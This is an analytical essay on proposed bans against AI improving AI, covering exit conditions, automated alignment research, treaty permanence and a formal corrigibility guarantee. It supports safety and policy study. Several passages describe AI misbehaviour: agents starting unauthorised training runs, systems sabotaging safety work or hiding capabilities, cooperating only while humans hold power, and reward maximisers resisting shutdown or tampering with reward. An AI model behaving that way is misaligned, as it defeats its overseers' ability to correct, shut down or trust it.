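# If humans can align superhuman AI by theory alone, can a ban on AI improving AI be permanent?

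## Bans on AI improving AI and the conditions for lifting them

A ban on AI improving AI forbids AI systems from doing the research or engineering that makes AI systems more capable, but still allows humans to do it. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed such bans, mostly as part of larger plans to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability before people know how to control it. Some of these plans foresee the world building very powerful AI later. Whether a ban could instead be permanent depends partly on whether humans alone could do the research needed to make such AI safe.

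### Why AI research by AI causes concern

The concern is that a company will use an AI system for AI research, producing a more capable system that does the next round of research better and faster, and so on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI to make AI safe, calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. Both human and machine labour feed into it, and the machine labour gets better as the technology advances. He thinks it is an open question where the loop leads and how quickly. In the bad case, it soon takes AI beyond what he calls the safety range, the capabilities that people can develop without losing control.

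The idea of AI improving AI goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can. The result is usually called an intelligence explosion. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The paper lists longer lives and great material abundance among the possible gains, and an AI takeover among the risks.

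Companies had begun to use AI in this way by 2024. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, pointed out that year that Anthropic and OpenAI openly said their current models were speeding up the engineers building the next ones. He was speaking in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, and said the danger grows as a company hands more of the work to a system it does not understand. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends tools to catch AI agents that misuse a company's computers, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. It also recommends that developers keep a thorough grasp of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does much of that work.

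Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems may have reason not to improve themselves, though he allows readers to take talk of an AI's "reasons" as metaphor. If he is right, an intelligence explosion seems less likely to start with a system rewriting itself unasked. But a company can also assign an AI that work, and the proposals below deal with that case too.

### Three kinds of restriction

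Public debate tends to conflate three different rules. The first is the ban on AI improving AI. The second is the ban on superhuman AI, which forbids building systems that far exceed humans at general cognitive tasks, whether humans or AI design them. Most of the texts call such systems superintelligence. The third is a research restriction, which forbids or monitors research that would advance AI capabilities, including research by humans.

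ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, contains the best-known proposal to ban AI from improving AI. Phase 0, "Safety", would create national laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions for safety is "No AIs improving AIs". Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", humanity would work on the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control.

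Miotti argues that the other conditions depend on this one. If a law caps the capabilities of AI systems but people can still use AI to improve AI, he thinks they could easily get past the cap, and the rest of the law would protect nobody. He adds that people could not follow the improvement if it ran at machine speed.

The condition applies only to what the plan calls found systems, meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it line by line. Human-written code may still optimise other human-written code. Miotti gave GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5 as a clear violation, and an AI that transcribes a meeting of AI developers as a clearly harmless case. He also left out the use of AI to design chips, and he expected courts to settle the cases in between.

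When the plan was posted online, one commenter thought the condition would turn out either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter. A co-author replied that the definition of found systems confines the rule to a very small subset of AI activities. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system is a found system. Both replies seem correct. The definition covers almost all modern AI, but the rule applies only when someone uses one found system to improve another. Most AI users would never notice the rule, but it would affect AI developers every day because they write much of their code with AI assistance. The main difficulty is deciding how much assistance is too much.

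A few months before *A Narrow Path*, a group of scientists had proposed a weaker restriction. Researchers from China and the West met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories of the resulting statement. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* allows an AI system to copy or improve itself only if humans explicitly approve this and help with it. It also covers an AI that creates a new system of similar or greater ability. The statement therefore rules out self-improvement without human involvement and leaves other cases to the judgment of whoever gives the approval. A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*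 still found the criteria for meaningful human approval unclear.

ControlAI has since tried to define the word in a draft UK law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The May 2026 draft makes it an offence to work intentionally towards AI systems that carry out AI research to a substantial extent while acting with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. An individual who breaks the rule faces up to life in prison. This rule would permit an AI that writes code for a plan a human approved stage by stage, so on this point the bill is closer to the Beijing statement than to the condition in *A Narrow Path*. On hardware it is stricter than Miotti was in 2024, because it counts the design of specialised AI chips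 as AI research. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The same bill also bans superhuman AI. It defines superintelligence as a system able to neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police to an extent that could seriously damage national security. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with a different definition in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), that definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The article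 describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both definitions depend only on ability, so a superhuman system that reliably did what people wanted would still be illegal.

The most detailed text for restricting research is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) followed it with a conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, signatories would give up developing superintelligence, accept limits on the scale of AI training, and let a joint technical body track the specialised chips that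 such training needs. They would also restrict research into algorithms and hardware that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. This last rule depends on what the research would achieve, so it applies to a mathematician working on paper as well as to an AI system. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if states adopted it today, but they concede that further advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

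The three rules prohibit different things. A team of humans who designed a superhuman system without help from AI would respect the ban on AI improving AI but violate the ban on superhuman AI. A company that let one AI redesign another, modest one would do the reverse. Lawmakers could also keep both bans but drop the research restriction, leaving humans free to study how to build better AI. Readers therefore can't properly assess a claim that "the ban" can or cannot be permanent without knowing which of the three rules it concerns.

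### Exit conditions and alignment research by AI

An exit condition is a stated condition for ending or loosening a restriction. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has issued safety rules. It would also prohibit superintelligence permanently, which here means only that the prohibition has no end date or exit condition. Congress could still amend or repeal it. ControlAI's UK bill has no exit condition either. MIRI's draft would remain in force until AI development can go ahead without the risks it lists.

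The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* do not serve as an end date. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the number was there to force clear thinking, since people can check whether the proposed measures together would really hold for that long. He also thought 20 years was a realistic time in which to build institutions and a science of intelligence. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the world should in principle wait for as long as the problem takes to solve, and that the figure mainly gives people something to rally around.

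Some proposals instead set conditions for starting a restriction. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that policymakers specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would be given incentives to shift money and computing power towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards research that makes further automation safer.

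If a ban exists because nobody can control superhuman AI, the natural condition for lifting it is that somebody learns how. The AI would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its designers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. *A Narrow Path* starts by acknowledging that nobody yet knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. Alignment researchers are trying to find out, and many of them expect AI to do a large share of the work.

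AI already does some alignment research. Carlsmith mentions systems that grade other systems' outputs during training, describe the internal parts of a neural network, and check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is gaming its reward. He envisions much more ambitious automation in the future, with AI that produces new ideas about alignment, criticises them, chooses and runs the experiments, and interprets the results. He reports that some AI companies focus on this kind of automation in their safety work, and he considers it the most important use of AI for safety.

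He gives two arguments. The first is that AI labour will be abundant and good, and refusing it would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, which he also calls the most dangerous. The second is that developers will apply enormous amounts of AI labour to making AI more capable. If alignment research has to rely on human labour in the meantime, it will fall behind, and people will soon face systems they cannot control.

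In the second part, Carlsmith expects this outcome only "absent large amounts of sustained capability restraint", and a ban on AI improving AI is a form of capability restraint. While such a ban holds, capabilities research also loses its AI labour, so human alignment researchers no longer have to keep pace with machines. That leaves the first part of the argument and Carlsmith's doubt that the world can sustain restraint on that scale for long. Because of this doubt, he puts a heavy burden of proof on any strategy that relies on restraint alone or on human research alone.

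Carlsmith would also prefer the restraint to come later. He suggests there may be a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet able to overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. If the world can delay for only a limited time, it should do so then, when AI can make use of the time, rather than use up the delay on an early ban. He does not press the point very far, because early restraint might equally make later restraint easier by giving governments practice at coordinating and the institutions to do it. He also acknowledges that systems in the sweet spot would be dangerous. They might sabotage the safety work or hide what they can do, and they could probably drive rapid progress in capabilities if someone set them to it.

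Carlsmith contrasts his own view with the view that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until there has been radical progress on alignment, so humans must make that progress first. MIRI's leadership, as he understands it, goes further and thinks that humans will not manage this either unless they first enhance human intelligence, under a long global pause.

A ban on AI improving AI could in principle avoid this dispute by letting AI do only alignment research. But a system that can do original alignment research also has most of the skills needed for capabilities research, and someone has to build that system first. The UK bill contains no such exemption. Its definition of AI research includes designing evaluation methods and reward mechanisms, which are a large part of what alignment researchers do, and good intentions are no defence for deliberately breaking the rule.

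A ban on AI improving AI has an AI-assisted exit if the condition for lifting it allows advanced AI to do alignment research, or if people can meet that condition only with advanced AI's help. The work that would justify lifting such a ban may require the systems it forbids.

At least one proposal, a theory-first route, would not need them. Humans would develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents good enough to design an aligned superhuman system before anyone builds one. Does this route remove the difficulty, and if so, can a ban on AI improving AI be permanent?

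## The argument from a theory-first route to a permanent ban

The case for answering yes to both questions has five steps:

1. A ban on AI improving AI needs an AI-assisted exit only if aligning superhuman AI requires research labour by AI.
2. If a theory-first route is viable, aligning superhuman AI does not require research labour by AI.
3. So if a theory-first route is viable, the ban needs no AI-assisted exit.
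4. Nothing else requires the ban to end.
5. So if a theory-first route is viable, the ban can be permanent.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. If humans can align superhuman AI with a theory they develop themselves, they don't need AIs to do the research, and by step 1 a ban needs an AI-assisted exit only if AIs have to do that research. Anyone who rejects step 3 must reject step 1 or step 2. Step 2 is hard to reject, because a theory-first route is by definition a plan in which humans do the work. A sceptic will usually accept step 2 but deny that any such route is viable.

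Step 5 does not follow from step 3 alone, because a theory would remove one reason for lifting the ban but there could be others. The argument therefore also needs step 4, which is a large claim. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions would give up potential benefits of AI. Weak enforcement could also end a ban, even one that everyone had good reason to keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes an immediate freeze on superintelligence as the safest choice if it is permanent and universal, but concludes that nobody could reliably enforce one among rival states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries and finds that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other.

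The conclusion also covers only one of the three kinds of restriction, the ban on AI improving AI, which could stay unchanged. A theory-first route ends with humans building a superhuman system, so completing it would require lifting the ban on superhuman AI or making an exception to it. A research restriction would have to allow work on the theory.

### Needing AI labour and wanting it

The weak point in step 1 is the word "requires". Suppose human mathematicians would take 60 years to finish the theory, but advanced AI could help them finish in 15. Aligning superhuman AI would not require AI labour, yet people might still strongly want an AI-assisted exit because it would bring the benefits of superhuman AI 45 years sooner. The restrictions would also have to survive for 45 fewer years, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may one day have to choose between the risk that a covert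 project builds superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

At least one detailed proposal relies on AI labour in this way. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, large numbers of AI systems at that level would do alignment research. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, before such systems exist, and they expect that the halt could last decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. The difference in length suggests why people want AI labour, though the two plans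 differ in too many other ways for it to show how much time that labour would save.

Adding a deadline can repair step 1. A ban then needs an AI-assisted exit only if people cannot align superhuman AI without AI labour before the ban fails or the world is no longer willing to wait. The argument remains valid, but "viable" in step 2 must now mean that humans could complete the theory by that deadline, not just eventually.

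Wanting AI labour is also not always a reason to want an exit, because much of the work that Carlsmith hopes to get from AI would not break a ban on AI improving AI. He suggests that AI could harden the world's computer systems against attack, watch for rogue AI activity, forecast risks, help governments negotiate, and develop better ways to inspect one another's projects. None of this makes AI more capable. The ban would still slow down some of these uses, because only humans could improve the systems that do the work.

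### Doubts about alignment research by AI

Lifting the ban for the sake of speed is worthwhile only if the AI labour is good enough and safe enough to use. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be either. They are responding to critics of a long halt, who say a short one would be enough if AI could take over alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to hand that research to AI before the company disbanded the team, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team is working towards the same goal. When Scher and colleagues wrote, no AI company had published a detailed plan for achieving it. They concede that such a plan might work if people far more cautious than today's AI developers carried it out, but they call relying on it an "irresponsible gamble".

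Scher and colleagues' first reason is that aligning superintelligence looks hard, so the first AI systems with roughly human abilities may not manage it quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them brings back the danger that the research was supposed to remove. The second reason is that people may not be able to trust the early systems' work. The systems must either be aligned, so that they really try to help, or be misaligned but controlled well enough that people can still get useful work out of them. Scher and colleagues find each of these unlikely on its face, and they think it would be hard to become justifiably confident that at least one of them holds.

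They give another reason when they explain why the world should not delay a pause. As long as nobody has trained an AI that can automate AI research, inspectors mainly have to watch training. Once such a system exists, they must also control how people use it, which takes much more invasive measures. A government that opens an AI-assisted exit and then regrets it therefore can't simply return to the old ban, because the systems would already exist.

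The best reply, from Carlsmith, addresses the point about ability. He describes an AI safety feedback loop, in which people use AI they can handle safely to improve their methods, their understanding of the risks and their capacity for restraint. These improvements let them safely handle somewhat more capable AI, which helps with the next round. In this picture, the first systems only have to help with systems a little stronger than themselves, rather than solve alignment for superintelligence.

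The loop eases the dilemma about ability but does not remove the problem of trust, because it starts with AI that people can already use safely for this kind of work. Carlsmith knows this and accepts that automated alignment research may not be viable. He argues only that the existing objections are too weak to justify giving up on it before anyone has made an extremely serious attempt.

That seems a fair point against permanently ruling out an AI-assisted exit on today's evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to allow one soon. Allowing it too early could do irreversible damage, whereas waiting mostly just causes delay, as long as the ban can be enforced. Much therefore depends on how long enforcement can last.

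If Scher and colleagues are right about AI and human researchers also fail, nobody will ever learn how to align superhuman AI. Nobody could then safely lift the ban, so it ought to last. The failure of alignment research could therefore be a reason for a permanent ban, as could the success of a theory.

### Kosoy's four strategies

The clearest statement of a theory-first route comes from Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, distinguishes an alignment strategy from an alignment metastrategy. A strategy is a broad approach to the technical problem, such as having an AI learn human values, or handing alignment research over to AI. A metastrategy is a plan for arriving at a solution in time, and it has to say what happens to the rest of AI development meanwhile. She compares four of them and prefers the one she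 calls conservative:

1. Stop all other work on AI capabilities, as far as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of intelligent agents until it supports methods of alignment that deserve high confidence.
3. Test the theory in experiments that would do as little harm as possible if it contained errors or if its assumptions failed in practice.
4. If the tests reveal problems, go back to the theory.
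5. If they do not, run gradually more ambitious tests until people are ready to deploy an AI defence system, which would protect the world from unaligned AI.

The plan relies mostly on theory, but from the third step on, people build and run AI systems, so a research restriction that ruled out every experiment would block it. Kosoy says the main way the plan could fail is that researchers outside the process might create unaligned transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly) before the defence system is ready. In 2023 she thought the theory still had a long way to go.

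In her account, the incrementalist metastrategy is roughly what safety-conscious AI companies present as their plan. Developers find an advance in capabilities by any means, including trial and error. They then look for a way to align the new design, preferably one that will also work for stronger systems, and check the result with experiments and tools for interpreting the AI's internals. They keep trying until the check succeeds. Then they deploy an AI defence system if current capabilities allow it, and otherwise look for the next advance.

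Kosoy has three objections to this, which she thinks reinforce one another. First, knowledge of a new capability can leak, and careless developers can build on it before anyone has aligned it. She admits that theoretical discoveries can leak too, but someone usually still has to turn the theory into a working system. Second, people have no good way to measure alignment. An AI might cooperate because it knows humans have power over it, and stop once they no longer do. Interpretability tools could help only if people had an independent reason to believe the tools work. Third, progress may come in jumps, and after a large jump the strongest AI may be far more capable than the strongest AI anyone knows how to align.

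These objections also bear on AI-assisted exits. Kosoy classes delegating alignment research to AI as a strategy, so in principle it could go with any of her metastrategies. In practice it fits the incrementalist metastrategy far better than the conservative one, because people must build AI capable of original research before alignment is solved and then judge whether its work is honest.

The butlerian metastrategy postpones transformative AI indefinitely. The name recalls the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. It has few advocates, and Kosoy finds it useful mainly as the extreme end of a scale on which most plans can be placed by how much, and for how long, they rely on stopping irresponsible research. She rejects it because the world would have to prevent unaligned AI without help from transformative AI, which she considers extremely difficult, probably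 much more so than solving alignment. She also argues that even if everything went well, humanity would give up enormous value.

The last one, the transhumanist metastrategy, also stops work on AI as far as possible, but then leaves the problem to humans with substantially augmented intelligence. Kosoy attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. She considers augmentation harder than alignment, possibly unsafe, and largely illegal to develop.

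The butlerian metastrategy is the only one of the four with no intended end. Kosoy's own plan also begins with a halt, but she wants it to allow time to finish the theory, so that people can then build transformative AI safely. MIRI similarly presents its agreement as a way to gain "breathing room", partly for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. People who favour theory therefore usually offer it as a way to end a halt, whereas the five-step argument uses it as a reason to make a ban permanent.

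The two uses are compatible because they concern different rules. Kosoy's halt covers capabilities work by humans and AI alike, and the butlerian metastrategy postpones transformative AI itself, whoever builds it. A permanent ban on AI improving AI would let humans build transformative AI once the theory was ready, so her objections to the butlerian metastrategy apply much less to it. Humanity would give up only the extra value of AI-designed systems better than any humans can design, and an aligned system built by humans might help enforce the ban. This approach combines her conservative plan for superhuman AI with a butlerian rule for AI improving AI, a combination she does not discuss.

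A reader can doubt Kosoy's mathematics and still accept step 3, because a viable theory is sufficient for it but not necessary. One commenter on her essay made nearly this point, arguing that she conflates taking longer with relying on mathematics. The commenter doubted that mathematics alone could get from atoms to human values in a form that engineers could implement, and thought machine learning, computer science and psychology were more useful for alignment, however long people take over it. Kosoy had already answered a related doubt by saying that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at such a theory before trying something else.

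Suppose the commenter is right and human researchers succeed by experiment. They might learn to break a neural network's computation into parts they understand and explain everything the network does. Finke mentions such progress as a possible condition for relaxing an international agreement. Success by human experimenters, or by augmented humans, would remove the need for an AI-assisted exit just as a mathematical theory would. Anyone arguing that a ban needs such an exit must therefore show that every human-led route, not just the mathematical one, will fail or take too long.

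This makes the defender's task easier, but some routes that seem to need only human labour may depend on AI. Carlsmith suggests using AI labour to develop the science behind enhanced human intelligence, including brain emulation. A ban on AI improving AI would probably allow this, but the plan would no longer rely on human labour alone.

### What "permanent" can mean

A permanent ban could be a ban without an end date, a ban without any condition for lifting it, or a ban that nobody has the power to amend. A law can have no end date and still state when it should be lifted. It can also have neither an end date nor a condition for lifting it and still be open to repeal, like the prohibition of superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill. This last kind of permanence is the useful one for the five-step argument.

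The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has some of these features but not others. Article XV gives it unlimited duration and sets no condition for lifting it. A country may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After leaving, it can still face sanctions or, as a last resort, attack if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that these barriers go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

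Under Article XIV, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus. The technical body can adjust many definitions and methods without an amendment, unless the council vetoes the change. The council must also hold a review conference every three years. The agreement has no end date, but the two governments acting together could change nearly everything in it.

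In their explanation of the agreement, Scher and colleagues are clear that they do not want it to last for ever. The conditions for lifting it may include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved alignment-related problems for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI;
- a single AI development project under global monitoring, which proceeds with due caution.

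Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. World leaders might also want to deal first with unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability, which the drafters expect to take at least years, even if alignment is quick. Their outline of how the agreement could unfold ends with the safe implementation of superintelligence. They regard the agreement as a long pause, although Article XV might make it look permanent if read alone.

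These conditions don't specify who or what has to do the research. Human mathematicians, human experimenters, AI systems or some mixture of them could build up the record of solved problems. In practice, the agreement would limit AI's role, because Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research. Unless the council loosened the limits for this purpose, humans would have to do most of the work, with help from the weaker AI that the agreement still allows.

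The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, has a simpler test for lifting a ban. Its signatories, more than 71,000 of them by July 2026, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts at least until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of how such a prohibition could work in practice.

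Like the MIRI conditions, the Statement leaves open who does the research, but it also gives the public a say. If most people did not want superhuman AI, the prohibition could continue however good the theory was. The signatories say that nobody may lift the prohibition before both conditions hold, but they do not say that anyone must lift it afterwards. Someone could therefore sign the Statement and still hope that the prohibition lasts for ever.

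Treaties without an end date are common. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both have unlimited duration, though states can withdraw with 90 days' notice from the first and three months' notice from the second. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. The drafters mostly addressed what happens if one state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. By this standard, a ban on AI improving AI would look ordinary if it set no condition for being lifted.

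In practice, however, a treaty of unlimited duration lasts only as long as its most important members want it to. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 without an end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also had unlimited duration, and the United States left it in 2002. Other such treaties end because something replaces them, as in 1994, when the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization took over the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

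International law also rules out the strictest kind of permanence. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose Article 54 allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. States can make it hard for one member to leave a treaty, but they cannot give up their power to end it together. If a treaty has no rule on withdrawal, Article 56 lets a state withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

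Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A completed theory of alignment would probably not qualify, since the members would have spent years hoping for it. If they wanted such a theory to change their obligations, they would do better to write that into the treaty.

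Finke himself has a mixed view of agreements that include no condition for relaxing them. It is easy to verify that nothing has changed, but states lose much of their freedom of action, and the restrictions may continue after the risks have gone. He is thinking mainly of limits on how much computing power developers may use for training. Such a limit is a proxy for danger, since large training runs are not dangerous in themselves, so people will want to raise it when they learn to do those runs safely.

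He believes some restrictions might need no lifting condition because they would target the danger directly. His possible example is a rule against AI that can replicate itself autonomously, although he warns that nobody can yet specify such capabilities in a way that resists manipulation. A ban on AI improving AI looks more like this kind of rule because it restricts an activity rather than an amount of computing power. But if an aligned superhuman system could improve AI safely, the ban is still a proxy for the danger, and step 4 is doubtful.

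## What a viable theory-first route would have to prove

Someone who calls a theory-first route viable could mean any of four things:

1. A solution exists, so some design for a superhuman system is aligned and a proof of this is possible.
2. Humans can find the design and the proof without research labour by AI.
3. Humans can find them while the ban still holds.
4. Humans can know that they have found them.

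The argument for a permanent ban needs all four. If no solution exists, a ban may still last, but only because alignment failed. If a solution exists but is too hard for human mathematicians, or would take them until after the ban had failed, the need for an AI-assisted exit comes back. And if people have a correct theory but can't distinguish it from a subtly wrong one, no careful government would let anyone build the system. The obvious way to settle the doubt would be to have an advanced AI check the work.

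Most of the evidence concerns whether a solution exists and whether humans can find it. Impossibility theorems rule out certain kinds of solution, and the theorems researchers have already proved give some idea of what humans can find. There is much less evidence about how long the remaining work would take. Kosoy's remark in 2023 that the theory had a long way to go gives no rate of progress. A proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so to know that a solution works, someone must also establish that the assumptions hold for a real machine.

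### The parts of a sufficient theory

A theory that justified building a superhuman system would have to supply:

- a formal account of the agent, which covers what it can observe, what it can do and how it chooses;
- a specification of what the agent should do;
- a proof that an agent of this kind meets the specification;
- a reason to believe that the system engineers actually build satisfies the assumptions of the proof.

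A theory-first route needs the formal account and the specification because the usual questions about AI are too vague to prove anything about. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, Will Petillo gives examples such as what it means to have goals, and whether seeking power follows from wanting things or is a human quirk. He thinks that asking them philosophically lets everyone take part, but that their imprecision also makes them intractable.

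Mathematics alone can't supply the last part. A theorem about an agent with a certain reward function applies to a machine only if the machine has that reward function, and finding out whether it does depends partly on engineering and measurement. This is why Kosoy's plan includes experiments after the theory.

### An example: an agent that accepts shutdown

A corrigible AI system lets humans correct it, modify it or shut it down. Corrigibility appeals to theorists because such a system could be safe to work with even if nobody had written down all of human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025, revised February 2026), by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi, provides one of the few worked-out guarantees of corrigibility.

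The formal account is a game between an assistant and a human. In each round, the assistant sees part of the situation and can send the human a message. It then either acts after disabling the off switch, waits for approval, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

The specification comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when asked, should not stop humans from pressing the shutdown button, and should not try to get itself shut down. Any successors it creates should respect shutdown too. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary task.

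An agent that simply maximises reward will resist shutdown whenever it expects more reward from carrying on, and will tamper with its reward if that yields more. Nayebi proves that no single stream of reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment with a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that are wrongly rewarded.

The proposed agent therefore has five separate utilities. The first, U₁, rewards it for waiting for approval. U₂ penalises it for changing the chance that the off switch works, U₃ rewards it for sending only true messages, and U₄ penalises it for affecting a broad range of other objectives, which serves as a measure of irreversible side effects. U₅ is the ordinary task, whose value lies between −B and B. The agent maximises a weighted sum:

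U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that no success at the task can make up for a breach of safety. For deference, the required gap is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

This follows from comparing what the agent would lose and gain by not waiting. It would lose 2α₁, because U₁ falls from 1 to −1. It could gain at most 2α₃ through truthfulness, α₄ through lower impact and 2Bα₅ through the task. If twice the left side of the inequality exceeds the sum of these gains, waiting is always better. Two similar inequalities rank truthfulness above impact and the task, and impact above the task.

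Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, every optimal policy in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. Nayebi argues that the weighted sum avoids the impossibility result, even though it is still one number, because the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate the task.

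Real systems learn their utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly, so there is a second theorem for small errors. If ε_model is the largest error in the agent's utilities and ε_ctrl measures how far its planning falls short of the best possible, then

Pr(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C depends on the safety margins that the designer chose. With C = 3 and a total of 0.01 in the brackets, the agent would fail at most 3 per cent of the time. Failure here means acting without approval, shutting itself down, lying or causing side effects.

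The extension to many rounds is weak because it covers only agents that care very little about the next round. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much the agent values the next round relative to the current one. Nayebi's theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B). Given the order of the weights, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that sum, so the theorem applies only if γ is below 1/11. Designers of learning agents often choose values close to 1.

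The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. Since 1/γ must be above 11, the factor for ten rounds is more than 2.5 billion. The true chance of failure may be far lower, but the theorem is useful for ten rounds only if the errors are almost zero.

The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents as a meter running from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = ½ and T = 10, this upper bound is about 99 per cent, so it offers little reassurance.

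Corrigibility also doesn't ensure that the agent does any good. Nayebi proves that a corrigible policy can do harm on average and that a beneficial policy can be incorrigible. To get benefit as well, Nayebi assumes that humans switch the agent off whenever they should expect, given what they know, that its proposed action would be worse than shutdown. With a superhuman agent, this may be the hardest condition to meet, because people would have to judge plans they could not have made themselves. The result on human benefit over many rounds is even stricter, since it holds only if the agent achieves the maximum value B in every round and makes no errors.

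The remaining requirement is a reason to believe that a real system meets the assumptions. The 2025 version says the framework can be implemented on current language models. It suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model produces a stop token, and truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy, and it treats the remaining work as ordinary machine learning. In the revised version, Nayebi says the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models and presents them as a guide to what engineers should estimate. This seems the fairer description, because learning the utilities accurately in untested situations is a large part of the alignment problem.

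The specification is not settled either. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for less than Soares and colleagues did. He wants the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing. The paper itself makes the requirement depend on the circumstances, replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request, and lets the agent encourage humans to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Nayebi's agent aims to avoid causing its own shutdown, so an agent proven to meet one of these specifications may violate another.

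Another concern is whether a corrigible AI would be useful. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method for making almost any goal corrigible without losing performance, and argues that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. An agent that waits for approval at every step would probably be slow. Slowness would matter less under a ban on superhuman AI than in an open market, because nobody could legally deploy a faster, less safe rival.

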